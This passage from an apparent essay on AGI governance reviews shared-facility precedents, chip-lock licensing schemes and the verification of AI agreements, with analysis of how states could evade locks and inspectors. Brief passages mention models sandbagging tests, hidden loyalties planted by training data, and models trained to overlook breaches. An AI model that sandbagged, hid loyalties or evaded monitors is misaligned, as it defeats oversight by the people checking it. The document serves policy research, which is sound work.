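Because shares leave the leader in control of the machines, states have sometimes owned facilities together instead. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought recommends following Intelsat, an international organisation that owned a worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought considers it a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes.

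When the United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964, votes depended on investment. The American company Comsat had 61%, western Europe about 30%, and Canada, Australia and Japan the rest. Everyone's share shrank as new members joined, but the formula kept Comsat above half. Comsat also managed the system. Its majority let it block any decision, and it needed the support of members with only another 12.5% of the votes to pass important ones.

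A permanent agreement replaced these rules in 1973. It tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites and capped each member's votes on the board at 40%. As other countries' use grew, the American share fell to about a quarter by the 1980s.

The United States thus accepted and kept to rules that reduced its own dominance. It had a practical reason, since a satellite call from New York to Paris needed a French ground station and the French telephone network. An AI leader might not need its partners in this way.

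The United States also kept considerable power outside Intelsat. In the early 1970s western Europe had no rocket that could launch large communications satellites, and the United States agreed to launch the Franco-German Symphonie satellites only if they did not compete with Intelsat commercially. In 1984 President Reagan cleared the way for private American satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. The other members still had their shares and votes, but the United States no longer had to do all its business through Intelsat.

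An AI leader could do the same by building a better system at home. This may be why Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says that most of the benefits of such a project would come from having a monopoly on developing AGI and from making it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Intelsat had no such monopoly. Bostrom notes that the Soviet Union and other socialist countries built a competing system, Intersputnik.

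### Urenco and Eurodif

Two European companies that enrich uranium for nuclear power stations show how much the location of a shared facility matters. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to create Urenco in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German energy companies share the rest. A committee of the three governments supervises the company and must decide important matters unanimously.

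Each country also hosts an enrichment plant, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany. If one government seized its local plant, the others would still have theirs. The arrangement has lasted for more than fifty years. But the partners were friendly and roughly equal in this technology, so it has never had to restrain a dominant member.

Urenco also shows the danger of spreading know-how. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme. Urenco's partners later allowed France and the United States to run plants with their centrifuges without receiving the designs. An AI leader could similarly let a rival run a model without giving it the means to copy the model, though the rival would depend on the leader for the next model.

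Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company, put its plant in a single country. France founded the company in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden, and built the plant at Tricastin in southern France. Sweden soon withdrew, and Iran took over its 10% share, which it held through a 40% stake in a French-Iranian company that owned a quarter of Eurodif. The Shah's government also lent $1 billion towards construction in return for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium.

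Iran's 1979 revolution came just as the plant was starting up. The new government cut back the nuclear programme, cancelled its uranium order and stopped its payments to Eurodif. When it later asked for uranium, France refused. The two governments argued over the loan until 1991, when France agreed to repay a total of about $1.6 billion. Iran kept its indirect share of the company but never received any uranium.

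Eurodif illustrates how little a shareholder can do in a dispute when the plant is in another country. It is poor evidence that a host will cheat a partner that keeps its word, because Iran was the first to stop carrying out the contract, so each side could blame the other. Iranian officials have cited the experience ever since as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

### When ownership held

| Case | What the other owners had | What the stronger party still needed from them | Result |
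| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | A non-profit's claim to profits above the cap | Very little, compared with new investors' money | OpenAI replaced the claim with a 26% stake |
| Intelsat | Votes, and ground stations at home | The other end of every international call | Their votes grew, but the United States later allowed competitors |
| Urenco | A third each, and plants at home | The others' consent and money | The partnership has lasted |
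| Eurodif | Iran had an indirect 10% share and a contract for uranium | Nothing essential once the plant was running | Iran got its money back but no uranium |

Owners' rights lasted where the owners had something useful in their own territory and the stronger party still needed them. A larger stake would probably not have helped Iran, which would still have had no way to get uranium out of Tricastin. Money was easier to protect than access, and both OpenAI's non-profit and Iran ended up with substantial sums, though neither received what its original agreement had promised.

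An AI version of Urenco would give each partner its own data centre, a copy of the shared model, and engineers who knew how to train the next one. This would protect a rival far better than shares in a foreign company, but the leader would be sharing power as well as benefits. The leader would also have to share every new generation of the model. If it stopped, its partners could still improve last year's model, but the leader would move ahead with a newer one. Urenco's partners depend less on continued sharing, because if one of them stopped, the others could go on building centrifuges that were about as good.

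## Can rivals be given a veto that works?

A rival with its own data centre and its own copy of a model would still need a veto to stop the leader from building something more powerful elsewhere. Britain once had a veto over the American atomic bomb, but lost it in less than five years.

### Britain's veto over the bomb

In 1943 Britain had good atomic scientists but could not afford the factories, so it offered to pool its work with the much larger American project. On 19 August Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed a secret agreement in Quebec. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, barred either country from using the bomb against the other, or against anyone else "without each other's consent". Britain also let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would get from atomic energy after the war. Like a rival in an AI deal, Britain contributed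 early and relied on the leader to be fair later.

In July 1945 Britain's representative on a joint committee consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. If he had refused, Britain could only have protested, because the bombs and the aircraft were American.

The promise to keep sharing also failed. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in a memorandum that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (quoted in a later history of the dispute by the State Department official Gordon Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*). After Roosevelt died in April 1945, officials could not find the American copy. Someone had misfiled it, apparently thinking that "Tube Alloys", the project's code name, referred to naval guns or boiler tubes. Congress knew of neither agreement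 when it passed the McMahon Act in 1946, which barred American officials from giving nuclear secrets to any other country.

President Truman had also signed a promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. When Britain asked for help with a plutonium plant, he replied that the words covered only basic science. The new prime minister, Clement Attlee, objected that Britain had voluntarily given up atomic work at home during the war. A rival that had closed its AI laboratories could end up making the same complaint.

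From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Congress learned of the British veto in May 1947, and senators pressed the American government to end it. In the deal of January 1948, Britain gave up its veto and the United States got most of the ore. The two countries also agreed to exchange information in nine fields, as far as American law allowed, but Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less than Britain wanted. A State Department briefing described the deal as an informal arrangement that did not need the Senate's approval.

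Attlee tried again in December 1950, during the Korean War. Truman told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, but declined to put this in writing, according to a note by the diplomat Philip Jessup (*Memorandum for the Record*). The next day's official statement said only that Truman wished to keep Attlee informed. American officials later asked the British to delete the promise to consult from their minutes.

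Cooperation resumed in 1958. By then Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, Sputnik, which made the US government keener to pool scientific work with its allies. Congress changed the law, and a treaty signed in July 1958 let the two countries exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials, but it did not restore Britain's veto. The United States started sharing again after Britain had built the weapons for itself, so the episode offers little reassurance to a rival that has agreed not to develop the technology itself.

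### Two keys for one missile

Around the same time, Britain did get a veto that worked. Between 1959 and 1963, the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in England. A British officer held the key needed to launch each missile, and an American officer held the key needed to arm its nuclear warhead. The British government could prevent a launch by ordering its officer not to turn the key, without having to persuade the American president or rely on a memorandum.

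Unlike the permissive action link, the lock mentioned earlier, the dual key gave a second state part of the control. But it covered only those 60 missiles, and the United States could use its bombers and long-range missiles without any British key. Likewise, a rival with a key to only some of the leader's AI chips couldn't stop the leader from using the rest, so nearly all the chips would need locks.

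### How a key for AI chips would work

The most detailed plan for such locks comes from a three-part study of *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler chip, the *guarantee processor*. All data going in or out passes through this processor, which can check what the AI chip is doing and block it. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret codes and can also burn out tiny fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

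The owner could set the rules for its own chips, but a group of states could also hold that power jointly. Suppose five states hold keys: the leader, the rival and three others. The chips do small jobs freely, but a large training run needs a licence signed by any three of the five. A company in the leader's country wants to train a model for 90 days:

1. The company sends the five governments a request that lists the chips, the maximum amount of computing and the safety tests it will run.
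2. Each government that agrees signs the licence with its private key, a secret number that nobody else knows. Every guarantee processor already stores the matching public keys, which can check a signature but not produce one.
3. The company loads the licence onto the chips. This needs no internet connection.
4. Each guarantee processor checks that nobody has altered the licence. It ignores unknown signers, counts each government once, and unlocks the chip if it finds three valid signatures.
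5. As training proceeds, each processor attaches a record to its results of how much computing went into them. The processors add these records up and stop the run if it exceeds the limit.
6. After 30 days the licence expires, and training continues only if three governments sign a new one.
7. The finished model leaves the chips only in encrypted form, and only other approved chips can decrypt it.

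The expiry date makes the veto work. The leader controls every cable into its data centres, so it could block a signal that ordered the chips to stop. But it can't forge a renewal, so the other governments can stop the run by doing nothing.

They can't stop the run at once, though. If they change their minds the day after signing, it can continue for another 29 days. One-day licences would fix this, but the governments would have to renew them every day. The chips also need a reliable clock. If a chip measured only how long it had been running, its owner could leave it idle and save up licensed time for later (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the study).

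### Deadlock or collusion

A rule of three signatures out of five gives the rival no veto, because the leader can sign for itself and then needs only two of the three states other than the rival. Requiring more signatures makes it harder for the leader to collude with those states, but also makes it easier to block a harmless run out of spite or to extract a concession.

To see how the two risks compare, suppose the leader always signs for its own runs. Each of the other four has a 90% chance of signing for a harmless run. If the run is dangerous to the rival, the rival refuses, and the leader has a 20% chance of bribing or bullying each of the other three into signing. If these chances are independent, the results are:

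| Signatures needed, out of five | Chance that the others block a harmless run | Chance that a dangerous run goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 0.01% | 49% |
| Three | 0.4% | 10% |
| Four | 5% | 0.8% |
| Five | 34% | 0% |

The last column depends on how well the other states can resist the leader, so requiring four signatures may be a less sensible compromise than it looks. If the leader becomes powerful enough to have an 80% chance of getting each of them to sign, a dangerous run goes ahead 90% of the time under the three-signature rule and 51% of the time under the four-signature rule. A rival that worries about the leader's future dominance should therefore insist that no licence is valid without its own signature.

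In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect every major power to reason this way. A majority vote would let the others throttle one country's chips or force a leading country to hand over its technology. So in the basic version of their plan, a few major powers must all sign any change to the rules the chips enforce.

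Those rules expire too, perhaps every three months, so nobody can keep using an outdated version. If the powers can't agree on new rules in time, all the chips lock. One power could exploit this by secretly breaking the locks on its own chips and then refusing to sign the new rules, which would disable everyone else's chips.

Aarne and Petrie would reduce this danger by letting some of the powers extend the old rules without the rest. If one signature is enough to extend them, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for a few of its data centres. If two of three powers must sign, any two could blackmail the third by withholding their signatures. The chips could also have a permanent minimum setting that allows small jobs, and also models the powers have already approved. A deadlock would then stop new research without shutting down hospitals,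 but nobody could force owners to fix a security flaw found later in that setting.

### Preserving a balance of power

Aarne and Petrie suggest a veto as one of several ways to keep one state from getting too far ahead. States could also cap the computing power used to train a model, cap the total in their data centres, or cap the abilities a model may show in tests. They could agree to share their best models, develop them only in a joint project, or limit the size of their armed forces.

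The simplest veto would let each bloc disable much of the other's computing power by withholding licences. A narrower one would cover only training runs that go beyond existing models, or much wider use of those models. It would be harder to build, because the chips would have to recognise such runs. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use the veto often. They think it would mainly help states that are behind persuade the leader to slow down or share technology.

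Leaders would much rather offer what Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*. The leader would keep its lead but promise not to undermine other states' nuclear deterrents or deploy new weapons that threaten them. Aarne and Petrie warn that the promise could probably cover only technologies people can foresee. By the time an unforeseen one appeared, a rival would be too far behind to bargain. The rival therefore has reason to demand a balance of power while it still has some leverage.

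Would states keep such an agreement? Aarne and Petrie test this with a simple game between two powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and losing a race is worth nothing. If one breaks the agreement, a race follows. With probability *R* the race ends in a catastrophe that is worth nothing to either. Otherwise, the power that broke the agreement has a chance *F* of winning a prize worth *W*. Neither power gains by breaking it as long as

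$$W(1-R)F < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as the first party to break it has less than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie consider these values reasonable, and think fast detection could keep the chance of winning below 74%. But if winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

The game assumes two evenly matched powers. A leader that was almost certain to win would break the agreement in the first case unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was above one in three. The locks could help by making the leader's victory slower and less certain. But if the leader found a way around them, the rival might need time to unlock its own chips before it could respond. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on monitoring alone would probably be more stable, unless a few hours of cheating could be decisive.

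### What exists in late 2026

No state appears to have given another a key to its AI chips, and the technology isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to monitor or control chips, finds that most of the readily available ones only monitor chips or rely on administrative enforcement. Off-switches, hardware-enforced licences, meters that count a chip's calculations and the flexHEG system for verifying claims still need research and development.

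Some of the components exist. Nvidia's chips include *confidential computing*, which encrypts data in use and can prove to outsiders how a chip is configured. Petrie and colleagues mention a prototype that used such features to test a model without revealing the model to the tester or the test questions to the developer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each new chip, so that an attacker couldn't unlock it by defeating just one. The same researchers had earlier proposed an off-switch that needs only new firmware, the basic software built into a chip. They say this would be faster to introduce but easier to defeat with a physical attack.

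Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that deploying locks could take two to four years if engineers could adapt existing chips with firmware or added parts and the work went smoothly. Locks built into new chips would be more secure but slower to arrive. Manufacturers would need one to four years to add them to all the leading designs, and older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the new chips would take over between mid-2030 and late 2034, and a leader could become dominant before then.

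American lawmakers are considering a much more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to forbidden destinations. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options. The industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

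A House committee passed a version in March 2026, and Congress may include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows periodic inspections, which would give smugglers time to move the chips, and that its deadlines are too long. A more basic problem for a rival is that the quoted requirement applies to chips sent to foreign countries, so it would help the United States watch other countries' chips but give nobody else any control over American ones.

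### Ways around the lock

The leader would have the locked chips in its own buildings, where its best engineers would have unlimited time to study them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the cases for the other's chips, so that neither would have a reason to leave a weakness it could use itself. Each chip could also contain two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock if they disagreed. They say this might, for example, raise the cost of security from 5% to 10%. They expect that inspectors would still have to visit, because nobody could be sure the cases would resist a determined state.

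The chips already in use have no such locks. If every new chip had a lock from today, and the total stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, unlocked chips would make up 40% of computing power after one year and 16% after two. But that 16% would equal all the AI computing power in the world today, less whatever had worn out. Inspectors would have to find the old chips and either monitor or remove them.

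The leader could also make new chips without locks. Aarne and Petrie accept that any state able to produce its own chips could leave the agreement this way, but they argue that it would happen gradually, giving others time to react. By the replacement formula used earlier for seized data centres, nine months of normal production would equal the existing stock. No country can yet make the most advanced chips by itself, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the parties could keep it that way by spreading the supply chain across several blocs. That would probably protect a rival more than the locks would, but a dominant leader might be able to build the missing factories.

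Finally, training a model of a given ability takes less computing power every year. If the amount needed keeps halving every eight months, then after two years a run just under the licence limit would produce a model that would take eight times as much computing power to train today. The states would have to keep lowering the limit, but under a unanimity rule the leader, like its rival, could veto any reduction. A developer could also build a large system out of separate models, each small enough to stay under the limit, though this would probably make the system less capable.

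### Why a veto can't compel sharing

A rival with a veto can halt a training run, but it can't use the veto to make the leader send it a fifth of the leader's income. An AI that refuses to break a treaty has the same limitation.

Sharing a model is a partial exception, because it happens on the chips. Aarne and Petrie consider a rule under which the leader's chips would not run a new model until the rival's chips held a copy. The copy would stay encrypted, so the rival could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back. But they say the handover would be hard to arrange without a trusted third party, and they think states would more likely enforce sharing by other means.

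The rival could also use its veto to demand payment. Suppose again that the leader owes it $500 billion a year, a fifth of an AI income of $2.5 trillion. If the leader's chips can't run at all without the rival's signature, a month without it would cost the leader about $208 billion, while skipping a month's payment would save only $42 billion. The leader would do better to pay, but the rival could use the same threat to demand far more than it was owed.

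A leader is very unlikely to give a rival that much power over its economy, and would certainly want to exempt its armed forces. A veto over new training runs would be easier to accept, but it would give the rival much less leverage, because the leader could stop paying and still earn money from the models it had already trained. If one of those models was good enough to make the leader dominant, the leader would no longer need the rival's permission to train another.

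## What could inspectors learn from inside a more advanced AI programme?

Inspectors can tell other parties when to use the remedies they hold against the leader, though inspection is not itself a punishment. A veto over new training runs is little use to a rival that can't tell whether the leader is running one in secret. A country that hosts the leader's data centres has to know when to cut the power, and the holder of an escrow deposit has to know when the leader has broken its promise.

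The leader may refuse to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, points out that others can take a refusal as a sign of a serious breach, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. Even a leader that expels inspectors therefore gives the rival a warning. The warning helps only if the rival still has a remedy and enough time to use it before the leader becomes dominant.

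### What inspectors would check

| The leader's claim | How inspectors could check it | How the leader could still deceive them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It has declared all its AI chips | Follow chips from the factory and count them in data centres | It runs a hidden data centre |
| The chips do only the work it has declared | Record power use and network traffic, and repeat samples of the work | It disguises forbidden training as ordinary use |
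| Its models lack certain dangerous abilities | Test the models | A model performs badly on purpose |
| The rival is getting its share of the gains | Audit accounts, and compare the shared model with the leader's own | It books AI income as something else, or keeps a better model secret |

A rival can see whether a payment has arrived, but it needs inspectors to find out whether the payment is really a fifth of what the leader earned from AI. If a carmaker uses AI to design a cheaper car, accountants have to decide how much of the profit came from AI. If a government uses AI to run its ministries, there is no income for them to count. Better technology would do little to settle these questions, so the deal would need precise definitions from the start.

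Sharing models is harder to verify than sharing money. If the leader has promised access to a particular model, inspectors only have to confirm that the answers the rival receives come from that model. If it has promised access to its best model, they also have to confirm that it has no better one, which requires knowing how it has used all its large groups of chips.

Baker and colleagues break that task into four questions:

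1. Did the leader really do the work it declared?
2. Did that work comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips do anything else?
4. Does the leader have chips it has not declared?

A leader that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the leader will build a hidden data centre. Their chance of catching the leader is then 20%, however much they improve their other checks.

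### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent *layers* of verification. Each layer is a group of similar methods that could answer all four questions on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | What it could establish | How ready it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features inside AI chips | Which code and data the chips used | Some chips have them, but attackers could probably defeat them |
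| Devices that record traffic between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Engineers still have to design and test them |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signs | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a willing insider knows about | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Whether people's accounts contradict each other | Could start with little preparation |
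| National intelligence | Any breach, including hidden sites | States already spy, but what they would find is uncertain |

The sensor layer would work roughly as follows. Suppose the leader declares that a data centre spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors rerun a random sample of the work on chips they trust and check that the answers are nearly the same. They also compare the site's electricity use with what the work should have needed. If the site used a third more than expected, the leader has to explain why. Measurement error would hide small breaches, so Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months.

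Features inside the chips could give a more exact answer, but their security record is poor. A graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. A hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

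Separate devices may be ready sooner. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) estimates that states might design, build and install them after as little as several months of focused work. That is plausible for making the devices, but it doesn't show that they would withstand a great power determined to fool them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both kinds of hardware until much more research has been done.

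Harack and colleagues also compare what states could verify today with what they could after five years of serious effort. States can already check that partners in a joint AI project are not misusing what they have pooled. They can't yet check rules about what a data centre computes, but should be able to after those five years. Rules for AI weapons would remain difficult to verify, because the weapons move around and armies want to keep them secret. A promise not to build certain weapons may therefore be the one that inspectors can check least, which is a problem if a rival fears attack more than it fears not receiving its share of the benefits.

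Human inspectors could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that they visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. But as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, such visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, in which inspectors would take hardware apart and watch for active deception, are not yet feasible.

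AI verification was still at an early stage in late 2026. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, according to *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. The think tank IFP has called for a fully verifiable data centre to be built. In November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that finding methods both countries can accept will take more research and testing. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who surveyed recent work without claiming expertise, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Those checks would show whether a site was off, but a rival that wants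 a share of AI income needs the sites to keep running.

### How many chips could inspectors find?

*AI 2040* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that the United States and China slow down AI development together, publish their AI research and check each other's compliance. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor, reports the group's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most of these chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power station can supply, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

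Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a similar figure in their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan. About 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. Monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. At the construction cost of $38 billion per gigawatt used earlier, that is $38 million to $380 million per gigawatt, which is cheap for a leader that wants rivals to believe it.

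The argument from electricity is stronger than the one from customer records. A record shows who bought a chip, but the buyer may have since sold or smuggled it. Records are also most useful for checking on a country that buys its chips abroad. If the United States is the leader, the most important records belong to an American company, which the government could order to falsify them.

By Epoch AI's figures, the missing 1.5% of the world's AI computing power would draw roughly half a gigawatt, about 40% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest single site. *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

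That depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. At the pace assumed earlier, after about four years the hidden chips could do what 67 times as many chips can do today. The leader's open programme would also have advanced by then, unless the agreement had held it back. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that better methods would eventually make such deals impossible to check, and suggests that cheap measures could slow this down.

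### Why a state might refuse to open up

Inspectors who count a country's tanks also learn where the tanks are, which could help a rival attack them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the *transparency-security trade-off* in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020). A state will accept inspection only if some level of openness would reveal cheating without making the state much easier to attack. Often no such level exists, so rivals keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

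Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply the idea to AI in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine the code and data closely to tell them apart. AI is also spreading through the whole economy and the armed forces, so such an examination could expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses unrelated to the agreement. They would prefer leading states and companies to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by running the two on separate hardware.

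Nuclear inspection is the usual precedent, but it is less reassuring than it looks. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit declared sites, keep accounts of nuclear material, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work. They report apparent breaches to the UN Security Council and leave punishment to others. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states tolerate inspections because a visit to a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's conventional forces. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits the agency with finding discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s and uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment sites in the early 2000s. But Iranian exiles had exposed the Natanz enrichment site in 2002, before inspectors confirmed what was there, and North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors could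 also draw on experts from countries with far more nuclear experience than Iran or North Korea, whereas inspectors in an AI leader's laboratories could not draw on experts from a more advanced country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, but they were roughly equal, and a missile is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, and argues that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing anyone's secrets. Harack and colleagues' main proposal is a neutral data centre, which the leader and the rival would build and guard together:

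1. As the leader's chips work, hardware in the chips or the network produces a *cryptographic commitment*. This is a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
2. The leader later sends the data, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there check the data against the commitment, so the leader can't substitute a harmless model for the real one.
4. They run the inspectors' tests, which the leader has not seen.
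5. Only the results leave the building.

If each result is only a pass or fail, a thousand results amount to 125 bytes, far too little to contain a model. The leader would still be taking a risk, because a valuable training method may fit on one page, and the leader would have to stop inspectors from smuggling it out through their questions.

This would reduce the trade-off considerably when inspectors know what to ask, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit. It would help less when they suspect a breach but don't know what form it takes. They would then want to look around freely, which the leader would be most reluctant to allow. The AI Futures Project would avoid the problem by making all AI research public, but that would give away the secrets that keep the leader ahead.

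### When the inspectors have worse AI

Even a leader that gives inspectors full access may reveal little if they can't understand what they see. The *verifier capability gap* is the difference between the AI available to the leader and the AI available to its inspectors. This gap is likely to grow as the leader approaches dominance, when the rival most needs the inspectors' help.

The gap matters most for checks that depend on understanding the models. Inspectors may have to recognise that some training data will give a model a hidden loyalty, that a model is failing a test on purpose, or that a harmless-looking research project will lead to a weapon. A more capable AI could help the leader hide all of these.

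Inspectors need no such understanding to count chips, follow shipments or confirm that a closed laboratory is still closed. They need some of it to interpret power measurements. Suppose inspectors believe that the declared work needs 100 megawatts, and the meter shows 100. If the leader has secretly found a way to do the same work with 60, it has 40 left for a forbidden training run. The meter is accurate, but the inspectors wrongly conclude that the declared work uses all the power, because they know less than the leader about how efficient its chips can be.

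A rival might therefore want to rely on the simplest checks, but *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the computing power used to train a model, won't be enough. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power may differ greatly in what they can do. Counting chips can limit the size of a secret programme, but it can't show that a declared one is safe for the rival.

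Whistleblowers could help because the leader's own engineers understand its systems, but they are more likely to expose a breach that involves many people. If each insider has a 2% chance of reporting a breach, independently of the others, the chance that at least one reports it is 87% when 100 people know about it and only 10% when five do. A leader whose AI does most of the research may need to involve only five people.

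Repeated inspections help, though less as the gap widens. If each one catches a breach with probability *p*, and they are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* inspections catches it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each inspection has a probability *p* of 0.3 of catching the breach, five inspections catch it with probability 0.83. If better AI lets the leader reduce *p* to 0.05, five inspections catch it with probability 0.23, and it would take about 35 to get back to 0.83.

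In the escrow example, where domination was worth 100, the penalty needed to deter an aggressive leader would be about 120 if inspectors caught 83% of breaches and about 440 if they caught 23%, assuming no false alarms. If each inspection also had a 5% chance of accusing an honest leader, the chance of at least one false accusation over five inspections would be 23%. Inspectors who caught only 23% of breaches would then accuse honest and dishonest leaders equally often, so no penalty, however large, would deter a breach.

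Inspections may not be independent either. Suppose there is an even chance that the leader's AI has found a trick that fools all the inspectors. Five inspections that would otherwise have a 0.83 probability of catching a breach then have a 0.42 probability, and extra visits cannot raise it above 0.5. Different kinds of check are therefore more useful than repeated visits by the same team, since an interviewer may notice something that a power meter does not show.

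### Helping the inspectors keep up

The most direct remedy is to give inspectors the leader's own best model. But the leader could have trained that model to overlook certain breaches. The leader could also hand over its second-best model, and inspectors would struggle to prove that a better one existed.

Inspectors could still use the model to find leads. If it flags a hidden program or an odd shipment of chips, people can often confirm the finding by simpler means, but they learn very little if it finds nothing wrong. The leader would probably insist that the model stay inside the neutral data centre, because its rival would be getting access to its most capable system.

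If both sides build the monitoring tools together, neither has to trust a model that only the other made. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same designs for monitoring devices, keep them as simple as possible and take some apart at random to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues add that many of these devices don't need the most advanced chips, so older factories could make them. Shared designs are probably the best way to make checks on power and network traffic trustworthy. This protection weakens over time, because the leader's AI may eventually find a flaw in the shared design that the rival's AI can't. The agreement would therefore have to let the parties replace the devices regularly.

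A treaty could also give the rival *fixed staffing rights*, such as 200 permanent places for its engineers in the leader's laboratories. These engineers would keep up with the leader's methods as they changed, while visiting inspectors would have to catch up on each visit. Kokotajlo imagines even closer contact for the deal in *AI 2040*, with hundreds of officials from each country constantly in touch, like allied staffs in the Second World War. But the leader would be right to worry about spies, and it could keep its real work away from the rival's engineers.

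A fixed number of inspectors would also matter less as AI took over more of the research. A right to computing power might hold its value better. If the inspectors could use 1% of the leader's chips for their own checks, their computing power would grow with the leader's. They would still need good models to run on those chips and a way to make sure the leader was not watching them.

Finally, the leader could accept a duty to pause when the inspectors fall behind. Baker and colleagues list temporary pauses among the possible responses to ambiguous evidence, after milder steps such as asking for clarification or making more intrusive checks. Tying the duty to the capability gap would require a way to measure that gap. For example, a neutral team could hide 20 sample breaches in the leader's records, and the leader would have to stop training new models if the inspectors found fewer than three.

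Inspectors who can catch a breach with probability 0.3 fail this test only about 4% of the time, compared with about 92% for inspectors who can catch one with probability 0.05. The test would distinguish good inspectors from bad ones fairly reliably, as long as the samples resembled what the leader might do. They might not, because a neutral team can hide only the tricks it knows about, and the leader's AI may invent others.

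The rival might also tell its inspectors to fail on purpose, to force the leader to stop training. To guard against this, inspectors from several countries could take the test separately, and training could continue if any team the rival had approved in advance passed. A leader that ignores the result is harder to deal with. Locks on its chips could enforce a pause on new training, but could not stop it from using models it had already trained.

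## Would staying open to attack keep the leader honest?

If inspectors catch the leader cheating, the rival needs a way to hurt it. The leader could provide one by leaving something it values exposed as a *hostage*, which the rival could destroy or keep if the leader broke its word. Rulers used to send their children to live at a rival's court for this reason.

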